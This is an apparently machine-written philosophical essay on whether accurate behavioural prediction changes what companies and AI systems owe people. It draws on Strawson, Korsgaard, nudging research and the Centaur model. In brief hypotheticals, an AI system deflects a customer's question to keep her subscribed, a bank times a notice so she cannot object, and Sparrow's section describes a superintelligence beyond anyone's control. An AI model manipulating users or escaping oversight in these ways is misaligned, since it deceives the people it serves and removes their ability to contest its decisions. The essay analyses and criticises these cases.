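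Some philosophers reject describing all this in terms of beliefs and reasons. Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people will stop using beliefs and reasons, at least outside daily life. Dennett replies that a more accurate system may be too cumbersome to use, and offers to discuss odds with anyone who wants to bet on a replacement. He attributes to Richard Rorty the view that the pattern is only in the eye of the beholder, and answers that people get rich by betting on what others will do, whereas astrologers get rich only by selling their predictions. Churchland and Rorty can both accept that the woman would act differently if she heard the news.

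In his master's thesis, *Dennett's Compatibilism Considered*, Puttergill (1997) accepts that Dennett has reconciled mechanism with explanation by reasons, but only in a thin sense of "reasons". He argues that when people blame someone, they assume that the person is the ultimate source of the action, and that a pattern in behaviour cannot establish this. If he is right, the woman could respond to reasons without being morally responsible for what she does.

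## The view that how people are predicted does not settle how they may be treated

On the third view, what a company owes a customer depends on facts about her that stay the same however anyone predicts her. The company does not have to know whether she counts as an agent or a device in its click model to decide where to put its cancel button. Defenders of this view disagree about which facts matter. The best-known version comes from P. F. Strawson, who wrote about determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier causes fix everything people do.

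Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, starts from how much people care what others think of them. If a man accidentally treads on a woman's hand while trying to help her, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but she would not resent him in the same way. Resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings are responses to the good or ill will people show in their actions. Strawson calls being open to such feelings the participant attitude, and contrasts it with the objective attitude, in which one sees the other person as a case to manage, cure or train. The objective attitude can include fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude.

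Mason (2013), in *Attitudes, Reactive*, illustrates the difference with a stranger on a bus who steps on your toe. You resent it until you learn that she has Tourette syndrome and that the step was a symptom. If you were wholly objective about her, you would regard everything she did that way, much as you regard the weather.

Strawson adds that someone who is wholly objective towards you can talk to you and even negotiate with you, but "cannot reason with" you and can at most pretend to. Sommers (2007), in *The Objective Attitude*, complains that Strawson hardly argues for this. A plausible argument is that to reason with you I have to be prepared to find that you are right, whereas to negotiate I need only a good idea of what you will accept, which I could get from a table of past settlements.

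### Why causes do not decide the matter

People ordinarily relax or drop the participant attitude for particular reasons. If a person didn't know what they were doing, or someone pushed them, we stop resenting the act but still regard them as someone we could resent for other acts. If they are a small child or suffer from delusions, we change our attitude toward the person as a whole. Strawson argues that we don't reason in either case that the person is someone to manage because their behaviour had causes.

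Strawson's best example is children. Parents train a toddler and gradually come to reason with her as she becomes able to take part in adult relationships. Strawson thinks it would be grotesque to describe this as her behaviour slowly ceasing to be determined. She may even become easier to predict. Parents can often predict what a twelve-year-old who keeps her promises will do better than they can predict a three-year-old, and they reason more with the twelve-year-old.

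According to De Mesel's *Taking the Straight Path*, Strawson later withdrew one of his arguments that determinism is irrelevant to responsibility and came to hold that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. So whether anyone deserves blame may depend on more than Strawson first thought. But the company can owe the woman an honest answer even if she could never deserve blame.

### A predictor that never has to stop

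Strawson accepts that people sometimes take the objective attitude towards normal adults, to escape the strains of a relationship, to help make policy, or out of curiosity. "Being human, we cannot, in the normal case, do this for long," he writes. A manager may spend all morning treating customers as traffic through a web page and still feel hurt when one of them is rude on the telephone. The click model has no such limit, and can process ten million customers for years without resentment or gratitude.

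If this human limit were people's only protection, they would have none against such a system. The argument is doubtful even for human beings. In *Excuses, Exemptions, and the Challenges to Social Naturalism*, Heyndels quotes the philosopher Gary Watson, who asks what the limit is supposed to prove. If there were a good reason to give up the participant attitude, our inability to do so would not make it a worse reason.

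Strawson's second reply also applies to machines. He says that if we could choose whether to keep the participant attitude, the rational choice would depend on what human life would gain or lose, not on whether determinism is true. The accuracy of a forecast would presumably not matter either. This reply still allows some objective treatment. Engineers time traffic lights by treating drivers as a flow, and few drivers feel any loss. People would lose much more if nobody they dealt with at the bank, the clinic or the benefits office were open to argument.

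### What is true of everyone

In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020), Hieronymi reads Strawson as holding that we suspend the participant attitude when someone is incapable of ordinary relationships, where "ordinary" means statistically ordinary. The demands people make on one another adjust to what most of them can manage, so a limitation that everyone shares lowers the demands and gives nobody a reason to suspend the attitude. Hieronymi rejects the reading on which Strawson relies only on what people are psychologically able to give up. *Strawson's Ethical Naturalism* (Hieronymi 2024) sets out her interpretation more briefly.

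She imagines a society in which everyone naturally has the memory and self-control of someone fairly drunk. Its members would expect less of one another rather than constantly make allowances, and an outburst that we would find insulting would be unremarkable. Similarly, if an AI system could forecast everybody's choices from the time of day and the layout of a page, that would be a fact about ordinary people, and it could not show that they were all unfit for ordinary relationships.

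This argument does not depend on how long the predictor can stay objective, but Heyndels points out that the appeal to statistics does not cover people who take the objective attitude towards normal adults for their own purposes. The company does this, since it thinks nothing is wrong with the woman and manages her for profit. Hieronymi replies that taking this attitude towards everyone, all the time, would mean leaving the human form of social life, which we could have no reason to do. Heyndels doubts that this will convince Strawson's opponents. Hieronymi's reply is also about human beings, and an AI system may have no such social life to leave, but the company's managers do, and for now they decide how the click model is used.

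The other gap concerns who counts as ordinary. Suppose a visitor with perfect memory and self-control arrived in the drunken society. By her own people's standards, everyone there would be incapacitated, and a sufficiently capable AI system might classify all of us as incapacitated too. Hieronymi allows that a school classroom and a home for people with failing memories can each have its own standards. This suggests, but does not prove, that the visitor should adopt the local ones.

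Hieronymi's account also implies that an insult can stop being one if it becomes common enough. If every company hid its cancel button, customers might no longer resent it. She replies that people also have ideals, such as equality, by which they can criticise what their society has come to accept. Reformers who do this often meet exasperation or worse, but if enough of them persist, the ordinary standards may rise.

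### Claims addressed to a person

The Kantian version of the third view does not depend on what is statistically normal. Korsgaard (1992), in *Creating the Kingdom of Ends*, follows Immanuel Kant in distinguishing between explaining what someone does and deciding what to do. Suppose it were a law of nature that poor and insecure children tend to become selfish adults, and that this had happened to Marilyn. A social scientist explaining her behaviour would be right to mention her childhood. But Marilyn cannot use it when deciding whether to do something selfish, because a hard childhood may cause selfishness without being a reason for it. Friends who argue with her address her as someone with a decision to make.

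The woman on the cancellation page is in the same position. If she learned that the click model predicted an 80% chance that she would leave without cancelling, she would still have to decide whether the service was worth the money. She could not answer that question from the forecast, and anyone who talked it over with her would have to consider it too.

Korsgaard concludes that holding someone responsible means entering a relationship with her in which each takes the other's reasons seriously, rather than having a certain belief about her. Facts about the person guide the choice to enter this relationship but don't fully determine it. Korsgaard thinks moral requirements govern the choice too, so a predictor isn't simply free to decline. Refusing to hold someone responsible can be patronising, and writing her off or treating her as an obstacle to work around carries some moral risk.

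In Kant's example of a lying promise, a man borrows money that he knows he cannot repay. The lender thinks she is agreeing to a loan, so she cannot accept or refuse his actual plan, which is to keep her money. He uses her as a mere means. The wrong is the same whether he chose her with an excellent model of who lends to strangers or asked the first person he met.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that people have the authority to make claims on one another. If someone is standing on your foot, you could try to make him feel sorry for you so that he wants your pain to stop, or you could tell him to get off, which gives him a reason based on your right to demand it. According to Korsgaard's commentary *Autonomy and the Second Person Within*, addressing a claim to someone involves expecting him to treat it as a reason for action. As Mason explains, Darwall also builds on Strawson's point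 that the good effects of blaming someone are the wrong kind of reason to blame him.

Suppose the woman calls the company and tells it to stop charging her. If its software treats the call as a sign that she may leave and picks the reply most likely to calm her down, the company has reacted to her call without answering her claim. This would be true even if the reply were a generous discount.

### Suffering

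Both Korsgaard and Darwall assume that people can give and respond to reasons. A defender of the first view might object that these abilities belong to the agent description, which a strong enough predictor no longer needs. The capacity to suffer is a ground for moral standing that avoids this objection. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote in 1789 that our treatment of animals should depend on whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Newborns have standing on this ground, and so do people with dementia who can no longer follow an argument.

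*Agents and Devices* gives a formula that compares two ways of predicting behaviour. If the formula classified a patient with toothache as a device, her tooth would hurt just as much. An anaesthetist who could predict every wince from the state of her nerves would know better when to give the drug and would have no less reason to give it. She does not have a toothache because she finds "pain" a useful description, so observers would not end it by switching to a better description.

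Basing moral protection on the capacity to suffer covers more beings than basing it on the ability to make claims, but it rules out fewer ways of treating them. It counts against hiding the cancel button only to the extent that the woman ends up frustrated or short of money. If the company could keep her subscribed by means she never noticed, and she was just as happy, she would have no complaint based on suffering. Kant and Darwall could still say that the company had bypassed her.

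### What treating someone as a device would involve

In her 1995 essay *Objectification*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum distinguishes seven ways of treating a person as a thing. The examples in the last column apply them to the streaming company.

| Form | What it involves | What the company might do |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | Using someone as a tool | Value her only for her monthly payment |
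| Denial of autonomy | Treating her as unable to run her own life | Overrule her decision to cancel |
| Inertness | Treating her as unable to act | Plan as if she only ever reacts to screens |
| Fungibility | Treating her as interchangeable with others | Refuse to look at her case because most customers like her stay |
| Violability | Treating her as having no boundaries | Read her private messages to improve the forecast |
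| Ownership | Treating her as something to buy or sell | Sell exclusive access to her to an advertiser |
| Denial of subjectivity | Ignoring her experience and feelings | Disregard how distressing she finds the page |

The list does not include predicting her mechanistically. The click model comes closest to fungibility, because it makes the same forecast for any two customers with the same record, and to denial of subjectivity, because it contains nothing about how they feel. But a model can omit her feelings without anyone treating them as unimportant. The company could use the same forecasts to decide how many staff should answer the phones at midnight.

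Nussbaum also argues that much depends on the rest of the relationship. Someone who rests her head on her lover's stomach is using him as a pillow, and there is nothing wrong with that if he doesn't mind and she generally treats him as more than a pillow. Conversely, understanding a person's goals in detail does not guarantee respect for that person. A con artist has to know what his victim hopes for and believes, but he still uses her as a tool.

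### Is a person whatever we treat as one?

The third view assumes that people have their standing before anyone decides how to treat them. In *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett discusses six conditions for being a person. One is that others take a certain attitude towards you, so treating something as a person is part of what makes it one. He compares this to being chic, which depends on whether other chic people think you are. If being treated as a person were all it took to be one, a predictor that never treated anyone as a person would have no persons to wrong.

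Dennett's other conditions for personhood are rationality, having beliefs and desires, being able to take the same attitude towards others, using language, and a special kind of self-consciousness. The woman counts as having beliefs and desires because the intentional stance works on her, even if the click model never uses it.

The end of Dennett's essay is more troubling for the third view. He says our grounds for attributing beliefs to someone weaken as we discover her irrationality, especially when we have a mechanistic account of her. A company that kept a thorough list of her mistakes would then weaken the case for regarding her as a person. But Dennett regards personhood as an ideal that nobody fully meets, and he thinks any threshold for it is arbitrary. He says we cannot always be sure that even we are persons. A list of the managers' own mistakes would also weaken the case for regarding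 them as persons, so the list of hers gives them no special right to manage her.

### Living with the objective attitude

Sommers accepts the conclusion Strawson wanted to resist. He thinks people are things, though "complex and exciting things", and that nobody deserves praise or blame. He imagines a woman called Sally who tries to take the objective attitude towards everyone. She regards a burglary much as she would a tree falling on her house, though she wants the burglar in prison to prevent further crimes. She warmly appreciates a stranger who drives over to return her lost wallet. She loves her husband while believing that his love for her has causes, just as people love their dogs without thinking that the dogs chose to love them. Cruelty still horrifies her because of the suffering it causes.

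Sommers also doubts that the objective attitude is beyond human beings. His example is Joshua, an Orthodox Jew who has felt certain since childhood that God exists. After years of reading and argument, Joshua finds that his belief has faded without his noticing. Sommers thinks our commitment to blame could fade in the same way, though perhaps not completely.

Sally's life is a good counterexample to the claim that the objective attitude must be cold. But Sommers defines the attitude more narrowly than Strawson does, as simply the view that people are natural objects who deserve neither praise nor blame. He initially leaves open whether it also makes them objects to be managed. Sally regards people as things but still reasons with them, arguing about politics and trying to persuade them, so her example supports the third view.

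Sommers concedes that Sally does not credit even heroes with dignity as autonomous agents. Her restraint seems to rest on affection, which an AI system with her beliefs might lack, and on her dislike of suffering. Neither would stop her from gently steering people towards what she thought was good for them.

### Holding both at once

Strawson calls the two attitudes profoundly opposed but "not altogether exclusive". In *Freedom and Forgiveness*, Allais takes him to mean that each involves a legitimate kind of explanation and that neither rules out the other. Korsgaard holds that a person cannot explain an action and decide on it from the same standpoint, but can do one and then the other.

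People predict each other as mechanisms every day and still reason with each other. A woman who knows that her husband is irritable when he is hungry may wait until after dinner to discuss where to go on holiday. She uses the effect of hunger on his mood to give him a better chance of thinking about what she says. If she waited until he was too tired to object, she would be using the effect of tiredness to avoid the discussion.

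The click model cannot combine the two attitudes because it attributes no beliefs or desires to anything. Dennett calls such a system a behaviourist. It could not recognise ill will or tell a demand from anything else customers say. To combine the attitudes, an AI system would need a second model that represented the woman's reasons, and it would matter how the two models worked together. Suppose she asks whether the service has dropped the series she follows. The system predicts that she will cancel if it tells her the truth and stay if it changes the subject to a new comedy. If it talks about the comedy, it is using its model of her reasons only to manage her, and is pretending to reason with her in the way Strawson described. If it tells her the truth, and uses its forecasts only to make the answer clear, it is at least behaving as a participant would.

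Whether behaving this way would be enough is disputed. Strawson's participant attitude consists largely of feelings, which the system may not have. Korsgaard gives more weight to being willing to act together on shared reasons. On her account, a system that reliably dealt with people this way would have a better claim to be reasoning with them, even if it never felt grateful or resentful.

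## The view that predictable people may be steered for their own good

Suppose the woman with the streaming subscription uses a budgeting app run by her bank, and the bank has the click model. The bank can see through the app that she has hardly watched anything since the spring, and the model forecasts that tonight she will again close the cancellation page without cancelling. On the fourth view, the bank may cancel the subscription for her unless she objects within a week. It would make no money by doing so. Some supporters add that her claim to be left to choose gets weaker as the bank's forecasts get better.

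People who defend this view need not deny that the individual they would steer is a person. Some argue that someone is always influencing her anyway, so the only choice is between good and bad influences. Others argue that the reason to let people choose is that they usually know how to get what they want, and that this reason doesn't apply where a good model shows they don't.

### Control that is already there

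The psychologist B. F. Skinner made the boldest version of the first argument in *Beyond Freedom & Dignity* (1971). He held that people do what their surroundings have rewarded them for doing, and that they credit an inner chooser, "autonomous man", only with behaviour that nobody can yet explain another way. "His existence depends upon our ignorance," Skinner writes, so each advance in prediction leaves less behaviour to attribute to him. Skinner argues that parents, employers and advertisers already control behaviour, mostly without much thought about the results, so a society would not free anyone by refusing to plan its control.

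Skinner thought the matter urgent because technology alone could not solve problems such as overpopulation, since better contraceptives help only if people use them. *Skinner's utopia*, a magazine profile that appeared just before the book, summed up its message as a claim that we can no longer afford freedom. The book spent eighteen weeks on the *New York Times* best-seller list, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher.

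The obvious worry is who controls the controllers. Skinner answers that we should look at the conditions under which they act rather than at their characters, and he points out that a pigeon in an experiment also exerts control over the scientist. The scientist does have to respond to what the pigeon does, but the pigeon cannot end the experiment. Similarly, the woman's clicks help train the click model, but they give her little say in what the bank does with it.

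Dennett (1978), in *Skinner skinned*, objects that Skinner confuses explaining something with explaining it away. We conclude that a patient saw nothing if a doctor traces his visions to a fever, but not if an optician traces the path of light from a tree to his retina. A history of rewards might likewise explain how the woman learned to weigh costs without showing that she doesn't weigh them. Novel behaviour is also a problem for Skinner. A man who has never met a robber before hands over his wallet at gunpoint, and would probably do the same if the robber passed him a note. Skinner has to say that the situation resembles earlier ones in which giving way paid off, but the resemblance seems to lie in what the man believes will happen if he refuses. Elsewhere in *Brainstorms*, the collection that contains this essay, Dennett says that satisfactory theories of human behaviour will have to include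 inner representations, though theories at another level may not need them.

Even if Skinner were right about the science, his political conclusion wouldn't follow from it alone. A cold morning may keep someone from going for a run, but the weather doesn't change in response if she goes anyway, whereas a company with a model that predicts her clicks tries something else when its first attempt to influence her fails. Planned control therefore adds something to the influences people already live with, and the fact that those influences exist doesn't justify adding it.

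### Giving up blame

Free-will sceptics such as the philosopher Derk Pereboom seem to give the fourth view more support. They deny that anyone is morally responsible in the sense of basic desert, which the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* explains as deserving praise or blame regardless of any consequences.

Pereboom's best-known argument compares four versions of a murder by a Professor Plum. In the first, neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain so that he reasons selfishly and decides to kill, although he would still respond to some reasons not to. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason this way. In the third, his community trained him to do so, and in the fourth, ordinary causes produced the same character. Pereboom thinks Plum does not deserve blame in the first case, and finds no difference between any case and the next that could make him deserve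 it. He concludes that Plum does not deserve blame in the fourth case either.

Pereboom's argument is about what Plum deserves, not about what anyone may do to him, so a sceptic can still say that the neuroscientists treated him terribly. The argument therefore doesn't show that the bank may steer the woman, even if a normal upbringing is no better than a team of neuroscientists. Pereboom also keeps much of ordinary moral life. We can still protest to wrongdoers, ask them to change and try to repair the relationship, all of which depend on their understanding reasons.

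Scepticism about desert does weaken one protection against detention. *Re-wiring Guilt* (2020) argues that advances in neuroscience support interventions that change offenders' behaviour over punishment for its own sake. Pereboom compares detaining dangerous people to quarantining carriers of a disease: the state may restrict them no more than safety requires, and must treat them decently and help them. But carriers have done nothing wrong, so the comparison might also justify detaining a man who has never hurt anyone if a model predicts that he will. Someone who believes in desert can object that the man doesn't deserve to lose his freedom, but a sceptic has to appeal to his right to liberty or to the model's errors, and the appeal to errors gets weaker as the model improves.

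### What people say about perfect prediction

Psychologists and philosophers have asked ordinary people whether perfect prediction would take away free will. *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter, 2014) uses a story about a woman called Jill, who spends a month wearing a lightweight cap that shows neuroscientists all her brain activity. They correctly predict every decision before she is aware of making it, even when she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second. On election day they predict that she will vote for Green for governor, and she does.

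In *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, Nahmias and Thompson report that 91% of the 122 students who read this story agreed that Jill voted of her own free will, and 90% that she was responsible for her vote. Only 21% agreed that her reasons had no effect on what she did. Another 166 people read a version in which the neuroscientists could also change her decisions without her knowledge. When the scientists changed her vote, 80% said that she lacked free will and 74% that she lacked responsibility. When they left it alone, only 74% said she acted freely, so the possibility of interference made some difference too. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter found a similar pattern when mind readers rather than brain scientists made the predictions.

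The answers suggest that most people see no conflict between perfect prediction and free will. Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, suspected that readers were changing the story without saying so. The researchers gave each of 102 people online one of the two versions and added questions about what Jill could have done. The last two rows exclude the four people who gave the less common answer about free will.

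| Answer | Scientists only predict the vote | Scientists change the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Jill chose freely | 94% | 0% |
| She could have voted differently after the brain pattern occurred | 69% | 12% |
| She could have changed her mind once she knew how she would vote | 84% | 21% |

If the brain pattern predicts her vote perfectly, she will not vote differently once it has occurred. Most of those who called her free apparently didn't accept this, and may have been imagining a very good forecast rather than a perfect one. They might also have meant only that she would have voted differently if she had wanted to. To rule out this last reading, Rose and colleagues ran a later experiment about pressing a button with the left or right hand, and asked whether someone with exactly the same brain activity could still use the other hand. People who read that the scientists only predicted Jill's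 choice tended to agree, averaging 5.2 on a seven-point scale, while those who read that the scientists had altered her brain averaged 3.1. The wording matters, though, because in another button experiment only 24% of those who called Jill free said that she could have used her other hand after the brain pattern occurred.

In *Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics* (2020), Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues found the same tendency among 1,296 people who read about other perfectly predictable worlds. In one, a supercomputer works out twenty years before a man called Jeremy is born that he will rob a bank.

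Many participants seem not to have imagined perfect prediction, so these experiments don't show that it leaves free will intact. The evidence for a contrast between prediction and manipulation is much stronger, because both research teams found a very large difference. That difference gives no support to the idea that people lose their claim to choose by becoming predictable. It also doesn't refute Pereboom, because most participants thought that Jill's reasons played no part when the scientists changed her vote, whereas Plum's reasons do play a part in what he does.

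A forecast can also influence people once they hear it. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), participants learned that an AI system had predicted their choice, then took either both of two boxes or only Box B. One box held a guaranteed reward. Box B held $3 if the system had predicted that they would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Some participants gave up the guaranteed reward, although nobody had told them how accurate the system was. Some philosophers consider this sensible for someone who trusts the forecast, but it means that a system's reputation for predicting people can change what they do.

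### From predictable mistakes to coercion

The other main argument for the fourth view is that people often make mistakes. John Stuart Mill opposed interfering with adults for their own good, partly because he thought each person usually knows their own interests best. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly replies that psychologists have shown how often people choose badly by their own standards. A smoker may want a long life more than she wants cigarettes, yet underestimate the danger and keep putting off quitting. Conly concludes that the state may sometimes take the option away, for instance by banning cigarettes. She would allow such a law only if it serves people's own long-term goals, it works, its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and no gentler measure would work as well.

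This is the strongest case for the fourth view because it doesn't require anyone to impose their values on the smoker. If she would thank the state later, she seems to have lost only some cigarettes and the chance to make a mistake.

But a mistake here means a failure to serve the woman's own aims, and a mechanistic model doesn't include aims. If she closes the page without cancelling, the bank can't tell from the click model whether she is procrastinating or has decided to keep the service for her sister's visits. It would need a model of her goals, or it could ask her. So better mechanistic prediction doesn't by itself strengthen Conly's case, and someone who stopped describing people in terms of goals couldn't make Conly's argument.

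Taking a choice away may also harm people even when it improves the result. *Give Me a Choice* (2024) tested AI systems that restricted users' options to different degrees. People decided more accurately when they had no choice, because the system's advice was very accurate. When they had a choice, they felt more autonomous and found the task more meaningful, and these effects grew over time. Conly could count the loss of such feelings as a harm. Someone who values autonomy for its own sake would say that feelings are the wrong thing to count, because people can feel in charge when they are not.

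### A pension form

In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein draw a milder conclusion from the same errors. They would use nudges to steer people toward what is good for them. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that shifts people's choices without removing any option or changing the incentives much. Thaler and Sunstein argue that someone has to design the form, the menu or the web page, and that no design is neutral, so the designer may as well choose one that helps people.

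Their favourite example is retirement saving. An employer can enrol new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, leave them out unless they opt in, or refuse to process their paperwork until they choose. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) is a study of a large American company that switched from opt-in to opt-out enrolment. Among recently hired employees, participation rose from 37% to 86%.

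If the two groups were otherwise alike, and nobody joined only when they had to ask, then out of every 100 new employees:

- 37 would join under either form;
- 14 would stay out under either form;
- 49 would do whatever the form did for them.

The argument for nudging is strongest for those 49, because either default the employer chooses will affect them. But the employer can't tell from their behaviour what they want. Some may have meant to save and never got round to it, while others may have needed the money for rent and never read the form. Many of the employees whom the company enrolled automatically also kept the default contribution of 3% of pay in a low-risk fund, which few earlier employees had chosen. Some of them probably saved less than they would have chosen to.

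The long-run benefit is also smaller than one would expect from the enrolment figures. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) estimated that automatic enrolment raised saving by only about 0.6% of income across nine company plans, after accounting for people who leave their jobs and withdraw their savings.

Other nudges usually do much less than defaults. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to about the 67th percentile. But journals publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected the same data for this bias and found an average of 0.04, which would move that person only to about the 52nd percentile. Plausible values for the corrected average ranged from zero to 0.14.

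DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided publication bias by obtaining all the trials, published or not, that two American government nudge units had run. The nudges, mostly letters and other messages, raised the behaviour in question by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals. An employer can learn little about pension defaults from an average over such different measures, but it is evidence against the idea that governments already have a general technique for steering people. Personal predictive models might make nudges more effective, but these averages can't show whether they would.

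### Whether nudges are unavoidable

Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, accepts that some defaults are unavoidable, because nobody could think about every choice they face, but denies that this makes nudges unavoidable in general. In many cases, people choose roughly the same way however the options are worded, and some framing effects shrink with experience. Sunstein counts even a sunny day or a romantic moon as part of the "architecture" around our choices. Koralus replies that one could likewise call uncharted rainforest garden architecture, but that would not mean anyone had to hire a gardener.

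The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch (2010) draw a similar distinction in *To Nudge or Not to Nudge*. Reminding employees of a deadline helps them act on their own judgement. Relying on them not to read the form gives them less control over how they judge the options, even if the employer means well and they are free to opt out. Hausman and Welch still think some nudges are justified, but they object to treating a nudge as harmless to autonomy merely because it leaves every option open. This seems right about the pension form. The 49 employees kept the right to leave the plan, but that right was of little use to those who never noticed they had a choice.

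### Steering at the scale of AI

A nudge that helps on average may not help the people who need it. Koralus cites evidence that warning labels on sugary drinks have little effect on people with poor self-control, and a larger effect on people who don't need the labels and dislike them. Sunstein suggests using AI to fit nudges to individuals. Koralus thinks the whole approach fails at this point, for two main reasons.

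One reason is accountability. Sunstein says that officials must be open about nudges and avoid manipulation. People can argue in public about a label that everyone sees, but if each person sees something different, they have no common experience to discuss. A general notice that an app "may contain nudges" would be as useless as a cookie banner. The other reason is learning. Every nudge depends on a model of what is good for people, and that model can go out of date. Employees once did well by accepting whatever pension they were given, but did badly when pensions changed and they had to plan for themselves. If an AI system makes the sensible option the easy one everywhere, people get less practice at noticing when that option is no longer sensible.

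Koralus also asks who would buy an assistant that showed them gruesome warnings, and infers that personal nudging would need central control. This inference seems hasty, because people do pay for apps that lock them out of their phones, though they choose that restriction themselves.

His alternative is an assistant modelled on a good philosophy tutor. He thinks a person's change of mind is still their own if it comes from considering questions that matter by their own standards. Suppose someone in a hurry is about to order fish from a good restaurant nearby, which she would also choose after careful thought. A banner showing today's most popular dish makes her afraid of missing out, and she orders that dish instead. The banner added information and removed no option, but she would abandon her new choice if she considered a few sensible questions.

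Skinner had already criticised this method. In his view, Socrates changed people's behaviour while appearing not to control it, and his pupils took the credit. Koralus concedes that a manipulator can also ask questions, and so requires the assistant to seek the truth too. One can partly check this by seeing how the assistant responds when the user reaches the "wrong" answer. A good tutor accepts a considered view that she disagrees with, whereas an assistant built to get people into pension plans would keep asking questions.

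### Training people to decide better

Skinner, Conly and the supporters of nudges all take people's errors as given. In *Nudging and Boosting* (2017), the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff instead propose reducing those errors through "boosts", interventions that improve people's own ability to make decisions, often by teaching them a simple method.

Suppose 1% of women screened for cancer have it. The test detects 90% of cancers but gives a positive result to 9% of healthy women. Many people think that a woman who tests positive probably has cancer. A short lesson teaches them to picture 1,000 women instead of using percentages. Ten have cancer, and nine of them test positive. So do about 89 of the other 990. Only about 9% of the women who test positive, nine out of 98, have cancer.

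Someone who learns this can use it on any test, including ones the teacher never thought of, and can see why it works. She can ignore it, because a boost does nothing without her cooperation. Where boosting is practical, it is the best answer to the argument from bias, because it removes the error that was supposed to justify the steering. But lessons take time, and nobody can take one for every decision. An employee who never opens the pension form won't attend a class on compound interest, so the employer still has to choose a default.

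### A kind master

Most of the objections so far would be much weaker if an AI system knew what people wanted, made few mistakes and always meant well. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that people would still be unfree. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Power is arbitrary when nothing forces its holders to follow the interests of the people it affects, as those people judge them. A kind owner may let a dog roam the house, but the dog has that freedom only as long as the owner allows it.

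One reply is that a friendly system would interfere only in our interests, so its power would not be arbitrary. Sparrow answers that this is also true of a benevolent dictator. On Pettit's account, power is compatible with freedom only if people can effectively contest its decisions and, as a last resort, remove whoever makes them. Many researchers expect that a superintelligent AI could defeat any attempt to limit it. If they are right, only its own wishes would restrain it. Sparrow concludes that concern for freedom gives us strong reason to stop research that might produce such a system.

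That conclusion depends on the system being beyond anyone's control. The bank is not, because the woman can object, complain to a regulator or move her money. In her case, Sparrow's argument supports preserving those checks. Good prediction can weaken them. The bank gives her a week to object, but if the click model can forecast when she reads her messages, the bank can send the notice at an hour when she almost certainly won't. She would still have the right to object, but the bank would have arranged in advance for her not to use it.

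## Whether the best predictive models leave reasons out

The mechanistic models that researchers can test on ordinary people mostly learn from records of behaviour. Supporters of the first view expect a strong enough model of this kind to predict people better than any account of their goals. But predicting people from their goals takes so little work, as Dennett's Earthling found, that a model trained only to forecast choices might end up doing it too. Much of the evidence concerns Centaur, a model that forecasts what people will do in psychology experiments.

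### Ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model that could already predict the next word of ordinary text. They gathered the records of 160 experiments and rewrote each participant's session in plain English. One transcript describes two slot machines, labelled B and C, and the goal of winning as many points as possible. It then records that the participant pressed C and lost 8 points, pressed B and got nothing, pressed B again and won a point, and so on. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people.

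The researchers trained the model on these transcripts but scored it only on the words that recorded a participant's choice. They left Llama's parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

They held back a tenth of the participants for testing and compared Centaur with unmodified Llama and with specialised theories, such as prospect theory, which describes how people weigh risky gains and losses. They scored each by its negative log-likelihood, averaged over choices, where lower is again better. Centaur scored 0.44, the theories 0.56 and Llama 0.58. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the theories and 56% for Llama. Among the experiments that had a specialised theory, Centaur beat the theory in all but one.

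Centaur also did well on some experiments that were not in its training data. In one, participants choose between magic carpets, whereas the training data had only a version with spaceships. Centaur's typical probability was 60%, against 54% for the best available theory. In another, participants choose among three options in a game that the training data included only with two. Centaur's typical probability was 66%, against 38% for the theory, which was barely better than guessing.

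In all these tests, Centaur's input included the instructions, which often state the participant's goal, as well as what the participant saw, every choice so far, and the result of each one. It could have predicted people by working out which choice would earn them points, or from patterns in their earlier choices, since someone who has just pressed C four times will probably press it again.

### Taking information away

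Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, concluded that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices. In one of their four experiments, participants judge a quantity from several cues. Xie and Zhu deleted the cues, leaving little more than a list of past answers. Centaur could still outperform the specialised theories without a task. In other experiments, they removed the past choices instead, and Centaur did worse than the theories.

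Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, used the four experiments in which Centaur had the largest lead. When they deleted the instructions, Centaur still beat the theories on all four. When they deleted everything except the letters that participants had pressed, it beat them on two. They also replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. A model that obeyed would have predicted only J, but Centaur still predicted what participants had pressed better than the theories did on all four. Liu and Ding infer that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

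The theories are easy to beat, however. In one of the four experiments, participants learn which trees grow best in two gardens. The published score for the specialised theory is 0.91, where lower is better, and tossing a coin would score 0.69. Centaur can therefore lose a lot of accuracy and still beat the theory. Liu and Ding did find that it predicted significantly better with the full transcript in every case.

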